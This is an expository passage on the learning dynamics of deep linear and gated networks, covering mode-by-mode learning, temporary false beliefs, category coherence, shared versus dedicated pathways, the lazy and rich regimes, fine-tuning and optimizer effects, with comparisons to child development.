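Rogers and McClelland's explanation of this behavior in their network closely matches the linear one. While all the animals have nearly the same representation, a weight change that helps the network predict that a canary moves also helps with the salmon. A change that helps it predict that a canary flies makes the salmon's prediction worse, so the two items' updates largely cancel. Once the later weights can use a distinction, the error signal reaching the earlier weights gets stronger, and changes to those weights sharpen the distinction further. The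 factor $a$ in the linear network's mode equation has the same effect. While plants and animals were separating in Rogers and McClelland's network, the signal from properties like "can move" was much stronger than the signal from "can fly" or "can sing".

In this simulation, the network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow, even though three of the eight items were yellow (the canary, the daisy and the sunfish) and only two had wings. The winged items also shared feathers, flight and the name "bird", whereas yellow was not tied to any other property in particular. By the linear rule, these four properties in two items have a strength of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$, against $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ for one property in three items (before the common scaling, and ignoring overlaps with other modes). Rogers and McClelland concluded that their network had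 no general bias toward broad categories. A broad class whose members have little in common, such as toys as opposed to tools, would not be learned sooner because of its breadth.

### Temporary false beliefs

Because a network learns broad modes first, it can temporarily predict something that was never in its data. For example, the correct value for whether a salmon flies is 0, and the four-item network's prediction starts close to 0. As with the canary, learning the living-thing mode raises the prediction to 0.25, and learning the animal-versus-plant mode raises it to 0.5, the share of animals that fly. Learning the bird-versus-fish mode then subtracts 0.5, which returns the prediction to 0.

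Those values are for completely separate stages. With a starting strength of 0.001, the stages overlap and the prediction peaks at about 0.36, near $4.7\tau$. With a starting strength of one millionth, it peaks at about 0.47.

The total error falls throughout. Gradient descent can lower it fastest by making the network temporarily wrong about whether salmon can fly while it gets most other facts about animals right. In a one-layer network that starts from zero, all the modes grow in proportion, so their contributions to this prediction cancel and it stays at 0. Saxe and colleagues proved that predictions in a one-layer network always move steadily toward their final values.

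Rogers and McClelland found similar errors in a nonlinear network with a larger set of 21 plants and animals. The pine was the only plant without leaves. After 1,500 passes, which included 150 presentations of the correct answer, the network still strongly predicted that the pine has leaves. It also failed to predict that the canary sings, although it already predicted correctly that the canary flies. Both errors faded as the network came to represent the two items differently from their neighbors.

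Children make comparable mistakes. In one study that Rogers and McClelland discuss, children who saw a picture of an echidna said it had feet, although none were visible. Some psychologists explain such answers by children's intuitive theories of how animals move. Children may instead classify the echidna as an animal and then fill in what animals usually have. The network simulations show that gradual learning could be enough to produce such answers, but they don't rule out the other explanations.

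### Category coherence

In the examples so far, every property fits into some pattern. In a large noisy dataset, a category might involve only a small fraction of the items and features. Saxe and colleagues asked how large it has to be before a deep linear network can find it. Their dataset has $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features. A category consists of $K_o$ of the items and $K_f$ of the features. Within it, each feature is present with probability $p$, and everywhere else with a lower probability $q$. Whether the network finds the category depends on a single number, the category coherence:

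$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}.$$

The first factor is a signal-to-noise ratio, which equals 1 if, for example, a feature is present 40% of the time inside the category and 10% of the time outside it. The second factor compares the area of the category in the data table with the square root of the area of the whole table.

If $\mathcal{C}$ is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. A wide enough network can still memorize the table, including its noise, but its strongest mode has no systematic overlap with the category. When $\mathcal{C}$ is above 1, the overlap grows with it. The threshold is exact only in the limit of very large datasets.

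The example from Saxe and colleagues has 1,000 items and 1,600 features. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of $1600/1265 \approx 1.26$, which is high enough for the network to learn it, even though it occupies only a thousandth of the table. A category of 35 items and 35 features has a coherence of 0.97 and is lost in the noise. Saxe and colleagues describe the 40-by-40 category as easily learned, but their own formula gives an overlap of only about 0.43 between the learned feature list and the true one, where 1 means perfect recovery. With 80 items and 80 features, the overlap would be about 0.88.

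Only the product $K_oK_f$ matters, so ten items that share 160 features do as well as 40 items that share 40. As with the pooled properties, a small category can do as well as a large one if its members share more features.

### When middle-level categories win

Adults usually call a robin a bird rather than an animal or a robin. Psychologists call middle-level categories like "bird" basic, and in some experiments people learn them before broader ones. The tree model can't produce this result because its broader splits are always stronger, so the network learns them first.

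Other similarity patterns can. The rule for eigenvalues still applies to nested categories: add up an item's similarities within its category and subtract its similarities to a sibling category. Let $b$ be the similarity between members of sibling middle-level categories, such as a bird and a fish, and let $z$ be the similarity across the broad divide, such as between a bird and a tree. If the broad category contains $n$ items and the branching is regular, the rule gives

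$$\lambda_{\text{broad}} - \lambda_{\text{middle}} = n\,(b - z).$$

The middle level therefore wins when $b$ is lower than $z$. Take eight items in four pairs, with a similarity of 0.6 within each pair and zero across the broad divide:

| Distinction | Eigenvalue if $b = 0.3$ | Eigenvalue if $b = -0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Broad (animal versus plant) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Middle (bird versus fish) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
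| Fine (one bird versus the other) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A negative $b$ means that birds and fish tend to have opposite features. This weakens what animals have in common and strengthens the contrast between birds and fish, but does not change the finest distinctions. The condition is demanding because a bird must resemble a fish even less than it resembles a tree. Similarity then no longer follows the hierarchy, even though the categories are still nested.

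Rogers and McClelland tested the influence of data structure in their nonlinear network. They trained it on names at three levels, such as "animal", "bird" and "robin", made all the names equally frequent, and changed only the items' properties. The network learned the general names first when the properties distinguished only plants from animals, the middle-level names first when the properties distinguished only middle-level groups, and the specific names first when the properties were random. With the original properties, the middle-level names had a small lead. The order of learning thus depended on the data, not on a built-in bias toward any level.

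### What child development supports

In several kinds of studies, infants make broad distinctions before finer ones. In the sequential touching task, researchers put a mix of toys in front of an infant and record whether the infant touches toys from the same category in succession more often than expected by chance. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* reviews a series of these studies, in which 18-month-olds distinguished animals from vehicles but not dogs from horses or cars from motorcycles. By 30 months, infants made the finer distinctions too.

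Looking studies give less clear results. In these studies, infants see a series of pictures from one category, and researchers then measure whether a picture from another category attracts more attention. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* reports that infants as young as two months form categories in these studies, and that the level of the categories depends on how similar the pictures are. Rogers and McClelland cite a study in which infants only three or four months old made a fine distinction, treating dogs as new after seeing a series of cats. These findings may be compatible with those from touching studies if looking studies measure what infants learn during the experiment, while touching studies draw on what they already knew. In that case, only the touching studies are evidence about the order of long-term learning.

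Word learning follows a different order, in which children tend to learn middle-level words first, according to research summarized in *The Categorization of Objects With Uniform Texture at Superordinate and Living/Non-living Levels*. Saxe and colleagues point out that this need not contradict the infant results, because naming tasks involve older children and because adults use some names much more often than others.

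These studies don't test the theory's mechanism. They did not measure the singular values of an infant's experience, so they can't show that the timing of a distinction depends on its strength. The broad-to-fine order alone also doesn't establish that infants learn gradually from correlated properties. Rogers and McClelland review rival accounts in which infants start with innate concepts or find certain features, such as legs and wheels, especially noticeable, and they accept that several of these factors may operate together. Their simulations also depend on which properties they chose to include. A better test would compare categories that are equally broad. If their account is right, infants should distinguish animals from plants, which each have many properties that occur together, much earlier than they distinguish equally broad classes whose members have little in common.

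## Shared and separate pathways in networks trained on many tasks

In the tree model, structure is shared when many items have the same properties. Structure can also be shared across tasks, as when a person who has learned to recognize a canary can name it, draw it or spell it. A plain linear network is a poor model of this, because every weight takes part in every task and the network can't ignore currently irrelevant inputs. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) adds gates that turn parts of the network on or off for each example. The resulting gated deep linear network is linear for any one setting of the gates, so most of the earlier mathematics still applies. The network as a whole can compute nonlinear functions because the setting changes from example to example.

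### Why a layer that many tasks use learns faster

The main example has $M$ input domains, which can be thought of as senses, and $M$ output domains, which can be thought of as ways of responding. On each trial, an item arrives in one input domain, and the network must produce the item's properties in one output domain. Each of the $M^2$ pairs of input and output domains is a route, and each route is a separate task. Training pairs each input domain with only $K$ of the output domains, so it covers $KM$ routes. The correct mapping from items to properties is the same on every route.

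The network has three layers of weights. Each input domain has its own first matrix and each output domain has its own last matrix, but all the routes pass through the same hidden matrix. The gates switch on only the first and last matrices that the current task uses, while the hidden matrix stays on for every task.

Suppose that training visits the $KM$ routes equally often. The first matrix of any one input domain lies on $K$ routes, so it is active for $K/(KM) = 1/M$ of the training. The same goes for each last matrix. The hidden matrix lies on every route and is active all the time. As before, one can follow each mode separately if the starting weights are aligned with the data. Let $c$ be the mode's weight in each outer layer and $d$ its weight in the hidden layer, so that the mode strength is $a = c^2d$. With unit input covariance,

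$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{1}{M}\,cd\,(s - c^2d), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c^2\,(s - c^2d).$$

The only difference from an ordinary three-layer network is the factor $1/M$, which slows the outer layers because each of their matrices is unused most of the time. $Mc^2 - d^2$ stays constant, so when all the weights start small, the hidden weight ends up about $\sqrt{M}$ times as large as the outer ones. Saxe and colleagues found approximately this ratio in simulations with seven domains on each side.

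In those simulations, each input domain was paired with only four output domains during training, so the network was not trained on 21 of the 49 routes, yet it produced the correct output on all 21. An item such as a canary produced the same activity in the first hidden layer whichever input domain was used. Every output domain had learned to map that shared activity to the correct output, so any trained input domain could work with any trained output domain.

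### The pathway race

Nothing in the task forces the network to use a common code. It could also learn every route separately, using different directions in the hidden layer, and still make no errors in training. To see why it doesn't, Saxe and colleagues compared networks that share to different degrees. Suppose that training covers all $M^2$ routes and that each hidden pathway carries $P$ of them (here $P$ counts routes, not examples). Such a pathway connects $\sqrt{P}$ input domains to $\sqrt{P}$ output domains. Each outer matrix then serves $\sqrt{P}$ routes and the hidden matrix serves $P$, out of $M^2$ in total:

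$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\,cd\,(s - c^2d), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,c^2\,(s - c^2d).$$

With $M = 10$ and a dedicated pathway for each route, $P = 1$ and both factors are 0.01. If all the routes share one pathway, $P = 100$ and the factor is 0.1 for the outer layers and 1 for the hidden layer. For the same weights and remaining error, full sharing makes the outer layers learn 10 times as fast and the hidden layer 100 times as fast.

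The speed of the whole mode lies between these two. Once the layers have settled into their natural ratio, $d = P^{1/4}c$, the equations combine into

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{P^{2/3}}{M^2}\cdot 3a^{4/3}(s-a),$$

which is the mode equation for an ordinary three-layer network with a different clock. The table applies it to the four items and seven properties, with $M = 10$ and a starting strength of 0.001:

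| Routes per pathway | Outer-layer factor | Hidden-layer factor | Speed of the whole mode | Living-thing mode half learned | Bird-versus-fish mode half learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dedicated) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 700τ | 1,780τ |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 280τ | 710τ |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 8.5 | 82τ | 210τ |
| 100 (fully shared) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 22 | 33τ | 83τ |

The weakest mode in the shared pathway is half learned long before the strongest mode in a dedicated pathway. In this case, the number of tasks that use a pathway affects how early a mode is learned more than the mode's strength within each task does.

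If one network contains both kinds of pathway, they compete to reduce the same error. Saxe and colleagues call this competition a neural race. By the time the shared pathway has half learned the living-thing mode, a dedicated pathway that started at 0.001 has grown by no more than about 15%. The shared pathway then removes the rest of the error, leaving the dedicated one with almost nothing to learn.

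### How many routes training has to cover

The advantage of sharing grows with the number of partners each domain has. By the same calculation, a fully shared pathway learns $KM^{1/3}$ times as fast as dedicated ones. With ten domains, it learns about 2 times as fast if each domain has one partner, 9 times as fast if each has four, and 22 times as fast if each has all ten.

In simulations with ten domains, Saxe and colleagues checked whether the network had learned the shared solution by testing it on routes it had never seen. It made large errors on these routes when each domain had few training partners. Once training covered about 40% of the routes, the network reliably learned the shared solution and handled the untrained routes too.

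They then tried the same test with images. They made 10,000 tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by combining 100 scramblings of the pixels (the input domains) with 100 shufflings of the labels (the output domains). They made another 1,600 tasks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by combining 40 rotations with 40 shufflings of the labels. In both cases accuracy on the trained routes was always high, and accuracy on the untrained routes caught up when training covered about 40% of all routes. This happened only with small starting weights.

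These tests show that the effect doesn't depend on a tidy table of four items, but they are still close to the theory. The gated networks were linear, and for CIFAR-10 their inputs came from a frozen nonlinear network already trained on the full dataset, so much of the difficult learning was done before the gated network began training. Scrambling pixels is also a linear operation, which a linear first layer can undo exactly. A common code was therefore available from the start, and the tests only examined whether training would find it.

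The 40% figure was observed in these setups, not derived from the equations. At 40% coverage, the calculated advantage over dedicated pathways is about 9 times with ten domains but about 190 times with a hundred, so it alone doesn't explain why the threshold stayed near the same percentage. Partly shared pathways, which are closer competitors, may matter more. The threshold fell to about 25% coverage when Saxe and colleagues added a mild nonlinearity to the networks for two sets of 1,600 MNIST tasks.

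### When tasks only partly agree

In all these examples, every route requires the same mapping, so a shared pathway never gives a wrong answer. In most collections of tasks, the required mappings differ. Even a tendency as general as gathering resources would help on some tasks, make no difference on others and take different forms across the rest.

Jarvis and colleagues studied tasks that only partly agree. Their network receives an item and a context and must output the item's properties. Some properties are correct in every context and others in only one. The hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero whenever their total input is negative, so the network in effect sets its own gates. With three contexts, the trained network behaved like four pathways. One was active in all contexts and learned the average answer. The other three, each active in two contexts, learned what was left over.

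No hidden unit worked for just one context, even though much of the task was specific to individual contexts. Each of the partly shared pathways produced some wrong outputs, which the others cancelled. These pathways were each active in three contexts out of four, or four out of five when there were five. Jarvis and colleagues proved that this is the fastest arrangement available to a ReLU network with one hidden layer on the three-context task, although the last step of the proof relies on simulating the two remaining candidates. The main reason is that removing any input or output from a pathway's data cannot raise its largest singular value. The order of learning was easy to see with a second hidden layer, where the common pathway formed around pass 500 and the context pathways only around pass 12,000.

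The result supports the race account in a case where nobody supplied the gates and sharing had a disadvantage. But the task is small and regular, and every context has the same items and shares a large block of answers with the others.

Sharing also affects which solution a network ends up with, apart from how fast it gets there. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, analyzed networks that train on two tasks at once. They looked for the solution with the smallest weights, on the grounds that gradient descent from small weights tends to end up near it. In a simple linear network, the cost of a solution is

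$$2\sum_i \sqrt{\beta_{i,1}^2 + \beta_{i,2}^2},$$

where $\beta_{i,1}$ and $\beta_{i,2}$ measure how much each task relies on feature $i$. If both tasks rely on one feature with strength 1, the cost is $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$. If each uses a different feature instead, it is 4. Networks therefore prefer to reuse features, but the discount is modest, and the data can overrule it. In simulations with partly overlapping tasks, the networks benefited from the common features and still learned the new ones.

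ReLU networks trained on both tasks at once benefited only when the tasks needed identical features, not merely similar ones. Networks trained on one task and then the other did benefit from similar features, because the second round of training could adjust the features learned in the first. Two tasks may therefore look similar to a person but have no features that joint training can share.

Measurements of trained networks also suggest that the amount of sharing depends on the tasks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes a search for ways to divide a network in two so that disabling each part harms a different task. For pairs of tasks with overlapping computations, even the best linear division did not separate the two tasks. These measurements were made after training, so they don't show that shared parts came to dominate because they learned faster.

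### When the network learns its own gates

Saxe and colleagues treated the gates as part of the dataset and left it to future research to explain how a network could find them. But in the routing task, the gates already solve half the problem, because they specify which inputs to ignore and where to send the answer. The weights only have to learn the mapping in between.

Learned gates can also separate tasks. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear network whose output is $\sum_p c_p W_p x$, where $W_p$ is the weight matrix of pathway $p$ and $c_p$ is its gate. Gradient descent trained both the weights and the gates on two unrelated tasks, which alternated in blocks without task labels. In the early blocks, the weights were overwritten at each switch. Later, each pathway specialized in one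 task, and changing the gates was enough to switch tasks.

A feedback loop produced this. If one gate is slightly more open during a task, its pathway learns more of that task, which strengthens the signal to open the same gate the next time the task appears. Meanwhile, a closed gate protects the other pathway from being overwritten. The loop needs gates that learn faster than the weights, a penalty that keeps the gates positive and limits their total size, and long enough blocks. Without the faster gates and the penalty, both pathways kept adapting to whichever task was current.

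Because the two tasks had no structure in common, this doesn't contradict the race account, in which shared pathways win by learning something every task needs. But it shows that the outcome can depend on the schedule and the gates' learning rule as well as on how much the tasks overlap.

Learned gates are also common in large language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Research has found that training can move these models toward either separate or shared pathways. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that, when data forms distinct clusters, the router learns to send each cluster to the experts that specialize in it. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that, after a language model had memorized its training examples, different examples began to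 pass through more similar sequences of experts. This is consistent with a move toward shared pathways, but it happens after memorization, whereas in the race the shared pathway leads from the start.

A learned router also gives early leaders an advantage that has nothing to do with sharing. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyzed how an expert recovers after the router has nearly stopped using it. Take two experts, and let $x$ be the probability that the router assigns to the neglected one. If that expert is now better by a constant amount $g$,

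$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2g\,x^2(1-x)^2.$$

When the probability $x$ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to $x^2$. An expert that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10% with the same advantage. Xu and colleagues also proved that, in a simple model where all the experts can learn the same target, none is shut out forever, but the imbalance can last for any fixed length of training if the experts learn slowly enough. An expert could therefore keep its lead because the router happened to give it a higher probability early on, even if another would serve more tasks. Developers often penalize uneven use of experts, which counteracts this across the data as a whole but not necessarily for each input.

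### Large steps can undo a pathway's lead

The account of the race assumes very small training steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied larger steps in a network of $H$ parallel linear pathways, each $L$ layers deep, which receive the same input and whose outputs are summed. With very small steps and more than two layers, a pathway that starts slightly ahead ends up carrying the whole mode.

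With larger steps, training begins the same way, but the leading pathway cannot keep its lead. Gradient descent is stable only if the step size $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves around the solution. If one pathway carries a mode of strength $s$ alone, the sharpness is $Ls^{2-2/L}$. Dividing the mode equally among all $H$ pathways multiplies this by $H^{2/L-1}$, which is about 0.54 for two pathways of 20 layers. For those two pathways with $s = 1$, the single-pathway solution becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 0.1. The network then overshoots back and forth, and each pair of swings moves some of the mode from the leading pathway to the other. At a step size of about 0.19, the two pathways end up with equal shares. Kim and Lee saw the same behavior in a small nonlinear network with three layers.

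This weakens the claim that the winning pathway keeps everything it has learned, but not the claim that it learns first. The experiment also doesn't show how large steps affect shared and dedicated pathways, because its pathways had no gates and all processed the same data, so none was more widely shared than the others. If large steps had a similar effect in the routing network, part of the mapping might move from the shared pathway to the dedicated ones after the shared pathway had learned it.

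### How consistent concept directions form

A network can also share structure without distinct pathways, by representing a concept the same way in different contexts. Consider a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting its average internal representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a direction for "square rather than circle", and doing the same for the blue shapes gives another. If the two directions are parallel, a rule for recognizing squares learned on red shapes will also work on blue ones. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives exact solutions for how the cosine of the angle between the two directions, $\alpha$, changes during training. It is 1 when the directions are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

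In their model, a shape mode separates squares from circles in the same way for both colors, and an interaction mode adds a correction that depends on the color. If the interaction mode's strength in the hidden layer is a fraction $\nu$ of the shape mode's (both measured as eigenvalues), then

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}.$$

The inputs and the correct outputs have such ratios too, $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$. However the weights start, as long as both modes are present at all, a network with one hidden layer ends at

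$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

With $\nu_x = 0.5$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, for example, the final value is 0.67. If either ratio is zero, as with ordinary labels that give shape and color separately, the directions end up exactly parallel.

The starting weights do affect how $\alpha$ changes during training. Early on, each mode grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue in the inputs times its eigenvalue in the outputs. If $\nu_x\nu_y$ is below 1, the shape mode grows faster, and $\alpha$ rises above its final value before the interaction mode catches up. The smaller the starting weights, the closer the peak is to 1 and the longer $\alpha$ stays near it. With small enough starting weights, the concept would look perfectly consistent throughout any training run of fixed length, even though further training would make it less so. The network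 again learns the part that applies in both contexts before the part that is specific to one, but here the high consistency is temporary, and the data determine how much of it remains.

More layers bring the final $\alpha$ closer to that of the correct outputs. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 for the inputs and 0.9 for the outputs, it ends at 0.68 in a single hidden layer and at 0.85 in the last of five. Yang and colleagues found matching trends in small convolutional networks trained on pictures of colored shapes. Smaller starting weights gave higher peaks, and deeper networks ended with more consistent directions.

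The exact solutions assume that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer and that the data are symmetric between the two values of each concept. In very wide ReLU networks, the final value depends much more on the inputs than in linear networks, and perfectly clean labels no longer guarantee parallel directions. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in such networks, applying a ReLU step never makes directions with a positive $\alpha$ more consistent and usually makes them less so. To test this in Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, they removed one nonlinear step and measured the directions for 18 concepts, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. All 18 became more consistent across word pairs. This supports the result about nonlinear steps in a model of practical size, but the model was already trained, so the experiment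 does not test the order in which the directions formed.

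## Conditions under which the order appears or disappears

Nearly every result so far has needed small starting weights. An example with two modes, with singular values of 2 and 0.5, shows how much they matter. If both modes start at a strength of 0.000001, the strong one is half learned at 3.6τ and the weak one at 13.1τ, a gap of about 9.5τ. If both start at 0.1, the times are 0.74τ and 1.39τ, and the gap shrinks to about 0.65τ. The strong mode still comes first, but the network learns the two at nearly the same time.

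Researchers describe this range using two regimes. In the rich regime, typical of small initial weights, a network's internal representations change substantially during training. In the lazy regime, typical of large initial weights, they barely change, and the network fits the data by slightly adjusting the random features it started with.

The half-learning formula can't describe a lazy network, however large $a_0$ is. At $a_0 = 0.25$, the weaker mode is already half learned before training begins, and if $a_0$ is above 0.5, that mode has to shrink. A lazy network has large weights but an output close to zero, which is impossible if the weights are both balanced and aligned with the modes.

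### What a lazy network does instead

With many hidden units, the two numbers $c$ and $d$ that described a mode become two lists. The first layer turns the mode's input pattern into a hidden vector $c = W^1v_\alpha$, and the second layer produces the mode's output pattern to the extent that hidden activity points along $d = W^{2\,T}u_\alpha$. The mode strength is their dot product, $a = c\cdot d$. If the vectors of different modes are nearly perpendicular, as they are in a wide network with random weights, then

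$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = \left(|c|^2 + |d|^2\right)(s-a).$$

Random vectors in a wide hidden layer are also nearly perpendicular to each other within a mode, so $c$ and $d$ can both be long while $a$ is close to zero. Suppose that each starts with squared length $g$. The product of $|c+d|^2$ and $|c-d|^2$ stays constant during training, and this turns the equation into

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2\sqrt{g^2 + a^2}\,(s-a).$$

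When $g$ is far below $s$, this soon becomes the familiar mode equation. When $g$ is far above $s$, the square root hardly changes and

$$a(t) \approx s\left(1 - e^{-2gt/\tau}\right).$$

Every mode then closes its gap at the same rate, as in a one-layer network but faster. The vectors need only move by about $s/2g$ of their length, which is 1% when $g = 100$ and $s = 2$.

| Starting weights | $s=2$ half learned | $s=0.5$ half learned | Gap |
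|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, $a_0 = 0.000001$ | 3.6τ | 13.1τ | 9.5τ |
| Aligned, $a_0 = 0.1$ | 0.74τ | 1.39τ | 0.65τ |
| Random, $g = 1$ | 0.30τ | 0.34τ | 0.04τ |
| Random, $g = 10$ | 0.035τ | 0.035τ | under 0.001τ |

Whether weights count as "large" depends on the singular values of the task. The same network could be lazy on a task that requires small changes and rich on one that requires big changes.

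A large imbalance between the layers has the same effect, as the two-layer equations showed. In the exact solutions of *From Lazy to Rich*, the last part of a mode's gap closes at a rate of $2\sqrt{s^2+\lambda^2/4}\,/\tau$, where $\lambda$ is the difference between the squared weights of the two layers. The strong mode in the example closes its gap four times as fast as the weak one when $\lambda = 0$, but only 7% faster when $\lambda = 10$. The paper also proves that a common random initialization scheme produces a uniform imbalance of this kind in very wide networks.

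Even a network with tiny random weights briefly behaves lazily. While $a$ is below $g$, each mode grows at a rate of about $2gs$, in proportion to its final strength, so the output is a scaled-down copy of the correct answer. Once $a$ passes $g$, growth becomes exponential and the strongest mode dominates. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) show in *The Accuracy Well* that this can temporarily make a classifier less accurate. Accuracy rises early, while the loss has barely moved, then drops as a few modes dominate, and recovers when the others catch up. For one simple task, they proved that accuracy rises to 100%, falls to zero and returns to 100% in the limit as the initial weights approach zero. They saw milder versions of this pattern in nonlinear networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects.

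Fast learning without stages can still change the hidden layer. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022) solved the two-layer equations for balanced weights of any size, aligned or not. If the weights are large and balanced, the network's outputs start out large and wrong, then improve quickly along smooth exponential curves. Yet the network ends with exactly the same hidden representation of the task as one that started with small weights and learned in steps. A hidden layer that mirrors the structure of the data therefore doesn't prove that the network learned the strongest parts of that structure first.

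### Small weights and the shared pathway

In the routing task, where many input and output domains share one hidden matrix, the size of the starting weights affects both when and what the network learns. Saxe and colleagues trained the network from random starting weights at a wide range of scales. It reached zero error on the trained routes at every scale, but gave correct answers on the untrained routes only when the starting weights were small.

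The hidden activity explains the difference. With small initial weights, a canary produced nearly the same activity in every input domain. When the initial weights were large, each input domain kept its own unrelated random code for the canary, so training an output domain on some of those codes taught it nothing about the others.

The race between pathways depends on compounding growth, which is absent in the lazy regime. Each route can produce the correct output with a small adjustment of its own, so a pathway shared by many routes never gains enough of a lead to dominate. All these networks fit their training data perfectly, so training error alone could not have distinguished them.

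### Starting from a trained network

Fine-tuning begins with weights that an earlier task has shaped, so the modes rarely start at the same value, and a weak mode can be learned first if it starts far enough ahead. If the mode with $s = 0.5$ starts at 0.1, it is learned before the mode with $s = 2$ whenever the latter starts below about 0.008. A head start matters far less when both modes start tiny. If the weak mode starts at 0.000001, the strong one would have to start below about $3\times10^{-23}$ to be learned second. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes a case in which balanced starting weights with no mixing between modes fail to produce sequential learning.

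Braun and colleagues' solution also covers all of learning a second task, because the final weights from one task can serve as the starting weights for the next. In their balanced linear networks, learning the new task eventually erases every trace of the old one. The error on the old task then depends only on the distance between the two tasks' correlation matrices, so one can calculate how much the network will forget before training starts. Networks with nonlinear steps typically forgot more than this calculation predicts.

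Some revisions are also much slower than learning from scratch. Suppose a network has learned a mode and the new task reverses its sign, as when two fish turn out to have had their labels swapped. The mode's strength $a$ has to go from $-s$ to $s$, and while it is negative the mode equation becomes $\tau\,da/dt = 2|a|(s-a)$. The speed falls to zero as $a$ approaches zero, so the exact solution unlearns the old answer and then stops at a saddle. In simulations, small numerical errors push the network off the saddle after a long delay. A one-layer network has no such delay. When Braun and colleagues instead gave the same items a new set of features with the same tree structure, the trained network learned no faster than one starting from random weights of similar size.

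Pretraining can still influence which solution fine-tuning finds when several fit the data. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own pair of weights and the features don't mix. They proved that fine-tuning selects the solution with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for using each feature depends on pretraining. With an initial scale of 0.001, equal layers, and output weights reset to zero before fine-tuning, their formula gives a penalty of 0.23 for assigning a weight of 1 to a feature that had a weight of 1 in pretraining, and 2.95 for assigning the same weight to a feature unused in pretraining. With an initial scale of 10, the two penalties are almost identical.

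Small weights at the start of pretraining thus bias a network much more strongly toward reusing the features it learned then. Making the weights smaller in the first layer than in the second weakens this bias but lets the network keep refining the features it reuses. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affected performance after fine-tuning in image classifiers and in small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on modular arithmetic. These results concern the final networks, so they don't establish the order of learning during fine-tuning.

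### When inputs vary by different amounts

When input variances are unequal, a mode's early growth still depends only on its singular value, which equals the variance of the input pattern multiplied by the correct weight on it. Suppose one pattern has a variance of 8 and a correct weight of 0.5, and another has a variance of 1 and a correct weight of 2, so their singular values are 4 and 2. If both start at a strength of 0.001, the network half-learns the first at 0.8τ and the second at 1.9τ, although the output depends four times as strongly on the second.

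That calculation assumes the inputs vary along the same directions as the modes. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, analyzed a case where they don't. Their two-layer linear network has a single output, and its inputs vary equally in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is larger. If all the variances were equal, the network would have only one mode to learn and its loss would drop once, but when the spike partly overlaps with the direction the network has to learn, learning splits into two phases.

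In the paper's main simulation, the spike has 21 times the variance of other directions. The correct weights are 0.30 on the spike and 0.95 on a direction perpendicular to it. The weights first grow along the input-output correlation, which points almost entirely along the spike because the variance there is so large. The paper's formulas imply that this phase takes about 1.7τ and ends with weights of roughly 0.31 and 0.05. The network has then removed about 70% of its squared error but has learned very little of the direction with the larger correct weight. It learns that direction in the later phase, which is slower because its speed depends on the much smaller variance there.

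A network may learn something early because it varies a lot in the inputs, whether or not many tasks share it. The analysis by Watanabe and colleagues covers only one output and one spike, with small starting weights, so it doesn't show how several output patterns would compete. They also note that the two phases are hard to tell apart when the spike is small or overlaps little with the answer.

### Muon, Adam and plain gradient descent

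Under spectral gradient descent, the simplified Muon that Dragutinović and colleagues analyze, each layer's weight for every mode rises at the same constant speed. Starting from near zero, the mode strength is

$$a(t) = \min(t^2, s),$$

with time measured in units set by the learning rate. The modes with singular values of 2 and 0.5 follow the same curve until $t = 0.71$, when the weaker one is complete. The stronger one finishes at $t = 1.41$. Starting weights have dropped out of the formula, so making them smaller does not bring the order back.

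A shared pathway's advantage comes from its larger gradients, so equal updates also remove that advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a routing network with seven input and seven output domains, pairing each input domain with two output domains. Gradient descent on small batches found the shared solution, which also worked on the untrained routes. Spectral gradient descent fitted the trained routes just as well but failed on the untrained ones.

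They also tested the full Muon optimizer on nonlinear networks. In one experiment, a small image classifier could identify a handwritten digit from its shape or from a single bright pixel whose position indicated the label. When the two cues disagreed, the network trained by gradient descent mostly relied on the shape, while the one trained with Muon mostly relied on the pixel. Making the pixel bright enough reversed the advantage because gradient descent then learned the pixel first, so a preference for strong patterns helps only when the strong pattern is the right one to learn.

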